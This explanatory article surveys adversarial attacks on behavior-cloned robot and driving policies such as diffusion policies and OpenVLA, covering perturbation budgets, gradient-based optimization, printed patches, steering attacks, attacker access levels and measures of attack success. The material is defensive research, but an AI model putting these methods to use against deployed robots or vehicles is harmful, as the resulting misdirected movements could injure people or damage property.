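# Adversarial perturbations of what cloned robot and driving policies see

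## Cloned policies and adversarial perturbations: the basics

Behavior cloning teaches a robot or vehicle to do a task by training a neural network on recordings of people doing it. The network, called a policy, maps an observation (camera images and often joint positions or other sensor readings) to an action, such as a small movement of a gripper or a turn of the steering wheel. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the observation, computed to make the policy's action wrong. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be a visible printed pattern on a table. Either kind can make the robot move in ways that no competent demonstrator would in the same scene.

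### The cloning loss

The training data are pairs of an observation *o* and the action *a* that a human demonstrator took at that moment. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a person move two small "leader" arms by hand while two larger arms copied the motion, and recorded images and joint positions fifty times a second. Each demonstration took 8 to 14 seconds, so the fifty demonstrations they used for most tasks give about 20,000 to 35,000 pairs.

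From there on, cloning is ordinary supervised learning. In the plainest version, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, include among their baselines, training searches for the network weights θ that minimize the expected squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\|^2$$

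Here π with subscript θ is the policy, 𝒟 is the set of recorded pairs, and the expectation is an average over them. The formula doesn't measure whether the robot finished the task. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* that such datasets contain no reward information, and Mandlekar and colleagues found that picking a policy by its loss on held-out demonstrations can lead to much lower task success. The formula also doesn't measure how the policy acts on observations unlike those in 𝒟, and an ordinary 𝒟 contains no doctored images.

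### One control step

Robomimic, a benchmark from Mandlekar and colleagues, is a useful example of how a cloned policy works, since many later attacks use it. A front camera and a wrist camera each provide an image of a simulated arm. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) attacks a version in which each image is 84 by 84 pixels with three color channels, so the two images together contain about 42,000 numbers. An image encoder, a standard vision network called ResNet-18, converts each image to a short vector. The policy combines these vectors with the gripper's position and orientation and the state of its fingers, then outputs seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it.

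A conventional controller turns those seven numbers into a target pose and computes joint torques 500 times a second to reach it, while the policy issues a new action 20 times a second. Each action moves the arm and slightly changes what the cameras record, and the policy uses the new images to choose its next action. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. A cloned driving policy runs in the same kind of loop but outputs a steering command instead of a gripper movement.

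A perturbation of the camera image enters at the start of this chain. The controller at the other end doesn't receive the image, so it tracks a bad target as closely as a good one. The final layer of the robomimic policies squeezes each output into a fixed range, which limits the size of a single movement but doesn't constrain its direction.

### The policy families

Attack experiments repeatedly test the same few policy designs. Plain regression, which papers usually list as "vanilla BC", outputs one action and trains on the squared loss above. This loss makes the policy average over demonstrations that disagree. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest squared error goes down the middle, which no demonstrator did. The policy can make this mistake without being attacked, and most of the other designs exist partly to fix it.

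LSTM-GMM adds memory and can represent several possible actions at once. A recurrent network (the LSTM) carries forward a summary of earlier observations, and the output is a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution over actions with several peaks (five in Mandlekar and colleagues' default settings). Training raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took.

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) introduced implicit behavior cloning, in which the network scores candidate actions instead of outputting an action directly. The network assigns a number, called the energy, to each pair of observation and candidate action, and training makes the energy lower for demonstrated actions than for alternatives. At run time, the robot searches among candidates and takes the one with the lowest energy.

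*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that generates actions by removing noise. The policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of future actions, using the encoded camera images at each step. The robot executes part of the sequence and then plans again. The encoder runs only once per plan, so a corrupted encoding affects every refinement step.

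VQ-BeT, described by Lee and colleagues, first compresses actions into a small set of learned codes, some coarse and some fine. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then predicts the codes from recent observations, and a separate output adds a continuous correction to keep the movement precise.

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), from Zhao and colleagues, takes four camera images and 14 joint positions and outputs target joint positions for a chunk of future time steps. Chunking is meant to reduce compounding error, in which a small mistake moves the arm to a position the demonstrations never covered, the next prediction is worse, and the arm drifts further. Across four simulated settings, average success rose from 1% with single-step prediction to 44% with chunks of 100 steps.

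Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are the largest cloned policies. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text from the internet and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. The resulting policy takes a written instruction along with the images. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a VLA of the same name, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations. The model divides each dimension of the action into 256 bins and predicts one bin per dimension in sequence, as a language model predicts words. It produces about six actions a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Its weights, data and code are public. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as the backbone of numerous later systems, which helps explain why it is a common target of attacks.

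*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller "action expert". The action expert generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and the model controls robots at up to 50 actions a second. The company pretrained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest model in the line as a steerable generalist.

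### The attack as an optimization problem

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Kalra and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,a)\big]$$

where δ is the perturbation, an array of numbers with the same shape as the image, and ℒ is the loss that suits the policy under attack. For plain regression, ℒ is the squared distance. For LSTM-GMM, raising ℒ lowers the probability of the demonstrator's action, and for implicit cloning it raises that action's energy relative to the alternatives. Against a diffusion policy the attacker makes the network mispredict the noise it has to remove, and against VQ-BeT the attacker makes it predict the wrong codes.

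The condition under the "max" is the perturbation budget, which allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than ε. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel of brightness 128 end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Kalra and colleagues' main experiments allow about twice that change. The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would notice the perturbation. In their sample images, it is barely perceptible at the small budgets and becomes plainly visible as ε grows.

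The standard way to find a good δ is projected gradient descent. (The name has stuck even where, as here, the attacker climbs.) It repeats one update:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient ∇ indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The update moves every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, and clipping then brings any value outside the budget back within it. The calculation uses gradients, as the policy's training did, so it requires no special insight into what the policy has learned. Experimenters often test random noise of similar size as a control, to separate the effect of the optimization from the effect of degrading the image.

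Since the formula averages over the whole dataset, its solution is a universal perturbation: one fixed pattern, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to every frame. The alternative is a per-frame perturbation, computed for each new observation while the robot runs. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, try both. No demonstrator is available at run time to supply the correct action *a*, so their per-frame version uses the policy's own action on the clean image as the reference. Per-frame perturbations can fit the scene exactly, but the attacker has to compute them within the control loop.

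All of this describes a disruptive attack, which only pushes the policy's action away from the correct one. In a steering attack, the attacker instead picks a target action, such as Chen and colleagues' example of "always move to left", and minimizes the distance between it and the policy's output.

To add δ to a camera image, an attacker must be able to alter the image between the lens and the policy. An adversarial patch doesn't require this access, because it is a pattern that the attacker prints and places where the camera will record it. The budget limits the patch's area, but its colors can be as vivid as the printer allows. The patch must also work from different viewpoints, so the optimization averages over random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

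An attack that maximizes the training loss does not always do the most damage. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, note that neighboring bins in OpenVLA's output differ by only about 0.007. A patch that shifts the prediction by one bin therefore counts as a successful misclassification but hardly moves the arm off course. To address this, they based their attack objectives on physical distance and direction of movement.

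### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in the update formula requires the policy's weights. Kalra and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the target's algorithm and architecture, trains or obtains a stand-in of the same type, and computes the perturbation on that. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses a stand-in trained with a different algorithm, and success depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one policy also harms another.

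White-box access is fairly realistic for robots, because developers publish the weights of models such as OpenVLA and users may deploy them unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private leaves attackers with roughly grey-box access. The term "black-box" can understate what an attacker knows. In Kalra and colleagues' transfer experiments, the source and target policies perform the same task and use the same kind of image encoder, and the perturbations come from demonstrations of that task. An attacker who knew nothing about the robot's task would start with much less information.

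### A short history

Behavior cloning is much older than the attacks on it. Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network for steering a land vehicle, in 1988, and Kalra and colleagues cite it as the origin of plain behavior cloning. Work on adversarial images came later, when Szegedy and colleagues (2013) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) showed that tiny changes to a picture could drastically alter an image classifier's output. Researchers first applied such attacks to cloned policies in driving. Boloor and colleagues attacked end-to-end driving models in simulation in 2019, using lines painted on the road, and Hall and colleagues studied attacks on cloned driving in 2020.

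Attacks on robot arms followed as the arms' policies improved. Chen and colleagues published what they believe to be the first attacks on diffusion policies in May 2024. Work on VLAs came next. *Manipulation Facing Threats*, a study of physical vulnerabilities (cited in *STRONG-VLA*, 2026), appeared that September, and Wang and colleagues published their patches in November. More recently, *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examined effects that outlast the patch itself. Defenses are still catching up. In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reported in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* that their defense raised a physical arm's average success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to only 45.8%.

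### Why attacks on reinforcement learners are a different case

There is a larger and older literature on attacks on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An attacker there can look for the perturbation that most reduces the expected sum of future rewards. A cloned policy is trained without rewards, so the attacker instead uses distance from the demonstrator's action as the loss to maximize. This distance is only a proxy for task failure, because a large deviation in open space may do no harm, while a tiny one during an insertion may ruin the task. Researchers therefore often report closed-loop task success alongside, or instead of, the loss.

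Cloning limits the defender more than the attacker. Kalra and colleagues observe that the usual methods for hardening reinforcement learners rely on reward estimates and repeated interaction with the environment, and the cloning setting offers neither. (They test their attacks in a simulator, but the policy doesn't learn there.) An agent with a simulator and a reward can practice under attack and discover how to recover, whereas a clone learns only from recordings. Its developers can try adversarial training by perturbing the recorded images and keeping the original actions as the correct answers, but the recordings seldom show a person rescuing the arm from the odd positions an attack can drive it into.

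## What counts as an action no human demonstrator would take

The claim that an attacked robot did something no demonstrator would do can mean that the robot failed its task, such as by leaving the cup on the table, that competent demonstrators would not have taken that action in that scene, or that the movement appears in none of the recordings. Attack experiments mostly count task failures, which are easily mistaken for proof of the other two.

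### Three examples

A missed grasp under attack is weak evidence of anything beyond task failure. If a gripper closes a centimeter to the side of a piece of foam, a novice at the controls might have missed in the same way, and so might the policy without an attack. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, attacked cloned policies that operated a da Vinci surgical robot on artificial tissue. Even without an attack, their π0 policy completed only five of ten suturing trials.

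With two of the three policies in that study, the gripper jerked far past its target, which is a much clearer scene mismatch. The motion itself may not be novel, since an operator carrying a fragment to a container may have made an equally long sweep. Only a search of the demonstrations would show whether one did.

A car that turns off a clear road may do so at an ordinary steering angle. Drivers turn the wheel that far at junctions every day, but nothing in this scene gives a driver a reason to.

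A little probability makes the difference exact. Let *p*(*a* | *o*) be how often competent demonstrators would take action *a* in scene *o*, and let *p*(*o*) be how often that scene occurs in the recordings. The overall frequency of the action is then

$$p(a)=\sum_{o} p(o)\,p(a\mid o)$$

For the car's turn, *p*(*a*) is well above zero because drivers often turn at junctions, but *p*(*a* | *o*) is close to zero on a straight, empty road. The demonstrator range for a scene is the set of actions for which *p*(*a* | *o*) is not negligible. An action outside that range is a scene mismatch, even if demonstrators make the same motion in other scenes.

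He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, produced a nearly pure case of mismatch without novelty. They trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each cup position, and then gave it images that had nothing to do with the task, including a cat and a dog. The policy still output an action sequence that closely matched one from the training set. To quantify this, they defined a similarity score:

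$$\mathcal{S}=1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}$$

Here τ⁽ʳ⁾ is the sequence the policy produced, τ⁽¹⁾ and τ⁽²⁾ are the closest and second-closest training sequences, and *s* is the average distance between matched points. A score of 1 means an exact replay, and 0.5 means a path halfway between two recordings. With distractors in view, the score stayed close to 1. If the arm reaches for a cup when the camera image contains a dog, the movement is very wrong for the scene, but a person made every part of it during the demonstrations.

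Nobody had optimized those images to do harm, and 30 demonstrations is a very small dataset. He and colleagues think policies trained on much more data may stop replaying recordings. Still, the result fits one detail of the surgical experiments, where the diffusion policy under attack moved smoothly and went wrong gradually, while the sudden overshoots came from the other two designs. Jin and colleagues did not compare the attacked movements with their recordings, so the connection is only a guess.

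### The hard case: OpenVLA's bins

OpenVLA's 256 bins per action dimension make the difference between mismatch and novelty unusually clear. *OpenVLA* evenly divides the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions in each dimension. The developers chose percentiles so that a few outlying actions would not widen the bins. As a result, the demonstrators exceeded the largest movement the model can output along any axis in about 1% of recorded steps.

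An attack on the camera image can influence which bin the model picks but can't add a bin. One of Wang and colleagues' attacks pushes the output toward whichever end of the range is farther from the correct action. Even if it works perfectly, each of the seven numbers stays within the range set by the demonstrators' data.

In a trivial sense, OpenVLA produces novel motions constantly. Each action has seven dimensions with 256 bins each, which allows 256⁷ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. The model's 970,000 demonstrations, at a generous thousand steps each, would contain about a billion actions. Nearly every possible combination is missing from the data, and many actions in a normal, successful run may well be missing too. An action's absence from the demonstrations is therefore informative only with a tolerance, such as the one in He and colleagues' score, which compares the distance to the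 nearest recording with the distance between neighboring recordings.

Novelty is more interesting over many steps, because a series of permitted movements can follow a path that no demonstrator took, for instance by moving left at full speed until the arm runs out of reach. Wang and colleagues saw irregular motion like this, including runs in which the gripper left the camera's field of view. This suggests that the robot took new paths, but they describe the motion from plots of a few trajectories and don't compare it with the demonstrations.

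Wang and colleagues also computed patches that push the commanded movement along one axis to zero. In simulation, targeting the first axis this way raised the average failure rate from 23.5% to 99.5%. Demonstrators often leave an axis still, but not when the object they have to fetch lies in that direction.

### What the measures can show

Task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the job, can show that an attack causes failures if there is a control. Wang and colleagues ran each of four groups of simulated tasks 500 times and counted a run as failed if it exceeded a maximum number of steps, so a frozen arm, a slow arm and a flailing arm all counted the same. Even without an attack, the model failed in 46.3% of runs on the group of long tasks. A rise from there to 100% is a serious result, but it doesn't show whether the arm did anything that a clumsy person would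 not.

A robot can also complete a task while departing from the demonstrator's actions. When Wang and colleagues held one of the rotations at zero, the failure rate on one group of tasks was only 37.4%, against 92% or more for most other dimensions. They suggest that the rotation is redundant in many of these tasks, so a robot can evidently deliver the object without turning its wrist as the demonstrator did.

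To measure the action itself, they introduced normalized action discrepancy, or NAD. For dimension *i*, let *aⁱ* be the demonstrator's recorded value and *âⁱ* the policy's output, with bounds *aⁱ*ₘᵢₙ and *aⁱ*ₘₐₓ. Then

$$\mathrm{NAD}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\hat a^{i}-a^{i}|}{\max\big(|a^{i}-a^{i}_{\min}|,\;|a^{i}-a^{i}_{\max}|\big)}$$

where *I* is the set of dimensions under study. The numerator is the error, and the denominator is the largest error possible from that starting point. Suppose a dimension runs from −1 to 1 and the demonstrator's value is 0.2. The farthest permitted value is −1, at a distance of 1.2. A policy that outputs −0.4 is off by 0.6, so its NAD is 50%.

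NAD is directly relevant to scene mismatch because it compares two actions for the same observation, but it uses one recorded action as the standard. When demonstrators pass an obstacle on different sides, a policy that goes right gets a large NAD if the recorded demonstrator went left, even though many people would also have gone right. NAD also needs a demonstrator's action for every frame, and there is none for the frames an attacked robot sees after it drifts away from the recordings.

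NAD doesn't predict task failure very well either. These are Wang and colleagues' averages for patches that they computed in simulation against the three position dimensions:

| Patch | NAD | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 23.5% |
| Random noise | not reported | 28.3% |
| Makes the model pick any wrong bin | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| Pushes the arm off its direction of travel | 14.5% | 89.7% |
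| Pushes toward the farthest permitted action | 17.9% | 100% |

The patch with the smallest discrepancy caused more failures than the patch in the row below it, so a modest error at every step can apparently make almost every run fail. The table gives no NAD for the clean policy or for one demonstrator measured against another, so there is no way to tell how far 11.4% lies outside normal human variation.

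Jin and colleagues' directional attack strength is narrower. It applies to steering attacks and gives the change in the targeted joint's action as a percentage of the original action, with positive values for shifts in the direction the attacker wanted. On debridement (picking up foam that stands in for dead tissue), one steering attack made the diffusion policy fail all ten trials, but its attack strength was −1.1%, meaning the joint had moved slightly in the wrong direction. Success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an attacker controlled the robot. Directional attack strength covers only one joint, so a value near zero doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere.

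Image similarity measures how much an attack changed the policy's input, not whether a human would have taken the resulting action. The usual index, SSIM, compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Jin and colleagues also computed a temporal version between consecutive attacked frames, which drops if the perturbation flickers. In debridement with the ACT policy, random noise and a per-frame disruptive attack both left an SSIM of 0.97, but the policy succeeded in nine of ten trials with the noise and in none with the attack. A high SSIM supports the claim that the picture hardly changed, but judging whether the robot's behavior looks inhuman also requires knowing what a person would have done with the same picture.

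Jin and colleagues came a little closer to human judgment with an informal test in which nine students from their laboratory watched recordings of attacked debridement runs and pressed a key when they noticed anomalous behavior. The average delay ranged from 1.8 seconds, for an attack that visibly slowed the video, to 6.3 seconds. With the two attacks that took longer to notice, the students tended to react after the gripper had drifted off the board or missed a grasp. The study gives no false-alarm rate for clean runs, so we can't tell how odd the movements looked compared with ordinary mistakes.

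A proper test of scene mismatch would show the same frames to several competent demonstrators, record what each of them did, and check whether the policy's actions differed more from theirs than theirs did from one another's. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues did this.

### Would the same image mislead a person?

If the altered image would also fool a human operator, the policy's mistake is arguably a human one. The standard definition of an adversarial example doesn't exclude such images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that adversarial examples are designed to cause a mistake, not to make a model disagree with human judgment. If disagreement with human judgment were required, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition.

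To try to fool people, the experimenters computed perturbations that fooled ten image classifiers at once, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blurring of the human retina. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the experimenters added the same perturbation flipped upside down, which degrades the picture about equally but barely affects classifiers.

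The perturbations had a modest effect. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels (calling an airplane a cat or a dog, for example), and they leaned toward the one the perturbation targeted. Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still see the original object.

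*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also tested people with unlimited viewing time. (Its brief-viewing experiment matches the 2018 one down to the number of people in each group, so it is best not to count it as a replication.) In three further experiments, with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered copies of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2 to 16 levels. People chose the copy that the networks favored only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment at the smallest budget, their choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make it.

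The effect is real but tiny, and the question made it easier to detect because the copies differed only in the perturbation. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels, roughly the perturbation limit Kalra and colleagues use against robot policies. A demonstrator shown such a frame would almost certainly still see where the cup is.

Perturbations made with adversarially trained classifiers are an important exception. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared them with perturbations made with ordinary classifiers, using the same limit on the total change to the image. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected them, but those from an adversarially trained network changed about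 90% of their answers. The experimenters could also get people to pick a chosen category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Spread evenly over the image, the limit comes to about 20 brightness levels per value on the usual pixel scale, so the alterations were not enormous.

Whether people would make the same mistake as a policy may depend on how the network used to create the perturbation was trained. An attack on an ordinary policy probably exploits features that people ignore, but an attack on one trained to resist perturbations might have to change the image in ways that would also confuse a human operator.

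Adversarially trained networks do not necessarily see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels with no time limit. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 85% of the time. The classifiers' figures are weak evidence, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one agrees with any given person, so their average has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the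 time.

Psychologists have also argued about whether people can guess the wrong label a machine will give an image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they can, across many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this and finds that agreement between people and machines falls to near chance once experimenters control the choice of images and labels. Even if an operator can guess that a network will call a pattern a toaster, the operator has no reason to treat it as one.

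In all these experiments, people name or compare pictures, whereas a demonstrator has to control a robot or car. The closest evidence about control comes from driving. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes a road patch, made to look like dirt, that causes an automated lane-centering system to steer out of its lane. In a user study, fewer than 25% of participants chose to take over the driving before the attack took effect, even with the least disguised version. Most apparently saw a dirty road that required no reaction. The study didn't test how they would have steered, but it seems unlikely that many would have followed the patch out of the lane.

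### Neighboring problems

Other problems can take a policy outside the demonstrator range. In ordinary distribution shift, the policy's own errors compound without any attacker, as in the example of a misaligned grasp in *Physical AI* (2026). With poisoned demonstrations and backdoors, an attacker corrupts the training data, so the policy is compromised before it receives its first image. Malicious instructions work through the text input of a VLA. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a command can send a robot to a different goal even though the command still reads normally. Hostile road users, which Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) simulate in *Driving in Corner Case*, change the traffic, so the cameras record a real danger and a human driver might crash too.

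## Why a small change in the image can move the action so far

The cloning loss covers only recorded observations, so it does little to limit how quickly the policy's output changes as the image moves away from them. An attacker needs only one direction in which the output changes quickly.

### What the demonstrations leave open

If a policy outputs a weighted sum of pixel values, and a pattern of pixel changes has a dot product of zero with every recorded image, then adding any multiple of that pattern to the weights changes none of the policy's predictions on the recordings. A policy that ignores the pattern and one whose output changes sharply in response to it therefore have the same loss. Images from a fixed camera over one table vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so many patterns meet this condition at least approximately.

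Control theorists treat the slope as a separate requirement. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions that guarantee a learner stays close to the path of the expert it imitates. The learner must match the expert's actions along the expert's trajectories and also the Jacobian, the slopes of each action with respect to each input. Both policies must be smooth, and the system under the expert's control must keep small disturbances small. Sufficiently smooth networks can meet the slope condition through ordinary training. But the inputs in this work are physical state variables, which demonstrations can cover much more thoroughly than the space of possible images.

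### A linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a purely linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. An 84 by 84 color image has 21,168 values. Suppose each has a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and the budget ε is 0.0625 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is about 16 of 255 levels, roughly the limit in Kalra and colleagues' main experiments. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, so all the small effects add up:

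$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = 0.0625\times 0.001\times 21{,}168\approx 1.32$$

If the action runs from −1 to 1, this is about two-thirds of the whole range. No single pixel value contributes more than 0.00007.

With uniform random noise inside the same budget, most of the effects cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon\,|w|\sqrt{n/3}=0.0625\times 0.001\times 84\approx 0.005$$

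The aligned change is about 250 times larger. The 1.32 depends on the arbitrary weight of 0.001, but the ratio is √(3*n*) for any weight. This helps explain why many policies keep working under random noise but fail under an attack of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained a deeper network on images with random noise to see whether this would protect it. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so training on it teaches the network little about that direction.

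The square root also appears in more general results. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a change in a random direction must be about √*d* times as long as the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer to have the same effect, where *d* is the number of inputs. For the image above, √*d* is about 145. The example gives a larger ratio because uniform noise doesn't use the full budget at every pixel. The proof also covers nonlinear classifiers whose boundary between classes curves only gently. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same scaling for uniform noise on linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can choose freely only within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change just ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint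 to notice.

The linear picture is incomplete because a deep network has no single set of weights from pixels to action. Its slope changes from frame to frame and even within the perturbation budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This contradicts the assumption that the network is nearly linear around each image, although attacks based on that assumption still work. Projected gradient descent accounts for the changing slope by recomputing the gradient at every step.

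The example also has only one output. A robomimic policy has seven, and one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights for all of them. A universal perturbation must line up across frames as well.

A linear model can't prevent thousands of tiny changes in the image from adding up to a large change in its output. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network could, in principle, keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images. The arithmetic for linear models therefore doesn't prove that a trained network must be this sensitive.

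### The image encoder

In a diffusion policy, the camera image influences the action only through the encoder, so any successful attack must change the encoder's output. The open question is whether the encoder magnifies the perturbation or passes on a small change that the rest of the policy then magnifies.

To investigate this, Chen and colleagues encoded 1,000 training images three times: clean, with random noise, and with a per-frame steering attack. The noise and the attack had the same budget, 3% of the brightness range. The team measured how far each moved the encoded features from the clean ones in two robot tasks. The attack had reduced success to zero in the first task, moving a can, but had no effect on success in the second, lifting a block. The successful attack moved the features much farther than random noise did, and across the two tasks, attack success was associated with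 a strong disturbance of the encoder.

This supports the idea that the encoder magnifies the change, but it is only a correlation across two tasks. Lifting a block may tolerate larger errors than placing a can in a bin. A stronger test would move the features by the same distance in a random direction and check whether the action errors are just as large. If they weren't, the direction of the shift would matter as well as its size, and the rest of the policy would be partly responsible.

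### Useful features that people can't see

Many robot policies use encoders designed for image classification, so explanations of attacks on classifiers probably apply to them in part. The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A feature, in their terms, is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation the budget allows:

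$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\ge 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean images, but an attacker can make it point the wrong way.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabeled. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% by guessing.

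In a stricter version of the experiment, the wrong label depended on the true one, so every cat might be labeled "dog". A network that learned the visible content would get every test picture wrong, but the trained network got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore have contained information, invisible to people, about real cats and dogs.

Networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features, which also explains why a perturbation that reverses those features in one network tends to transfer to another. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that attacks transferred most often to those that learned best from the relabeled pictures.

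Ilyas and colleagues' evidence comes only from classifiers, but their findings plausibly extend to cloned policies. The cloning loss rewards the use of any signal that predicts the demonstrator's action, whether or not a person could see it. If faint shading in a corner of the image varied with the gripper's position, the policy could come to depend on it. The equivalent experiment would be to train a policy on attacked frames paired with the wrong actions and then test it on clean frames.

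Even for classifiers, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that the hidden patterns are informative in any general sense. They trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that need no labels. On CIFAR-10, under every method, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that raw images gave, while non-robust features kept as little as 31% under the worst one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. This objection has limited force for robots, because behavior cloning is itself supervised learning and a cloned policy can still use shortcuts that work only with supervised learning.

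Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, argue that some attacks use no predictive features. To identify these attacks, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. An attack that also changes the copies' outputs probably exploits features that all of them learned, but an attack that affects only the original network exploits a "bug" in that network's particular weights. When they randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recolored attacked images that hadn't changed the copies' outputs, the network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time, while ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

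Crawford and colleagues' ordinary classifiers often failed through bugs at small perturbation budgets and mostly through shared features at larger ones. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that other causes might exist, so the disagreement is largely about how much each cause contributes. Robot experiments often use budgets in the larger range, but the threshold came from tiny photographs and may not hold for camera images.

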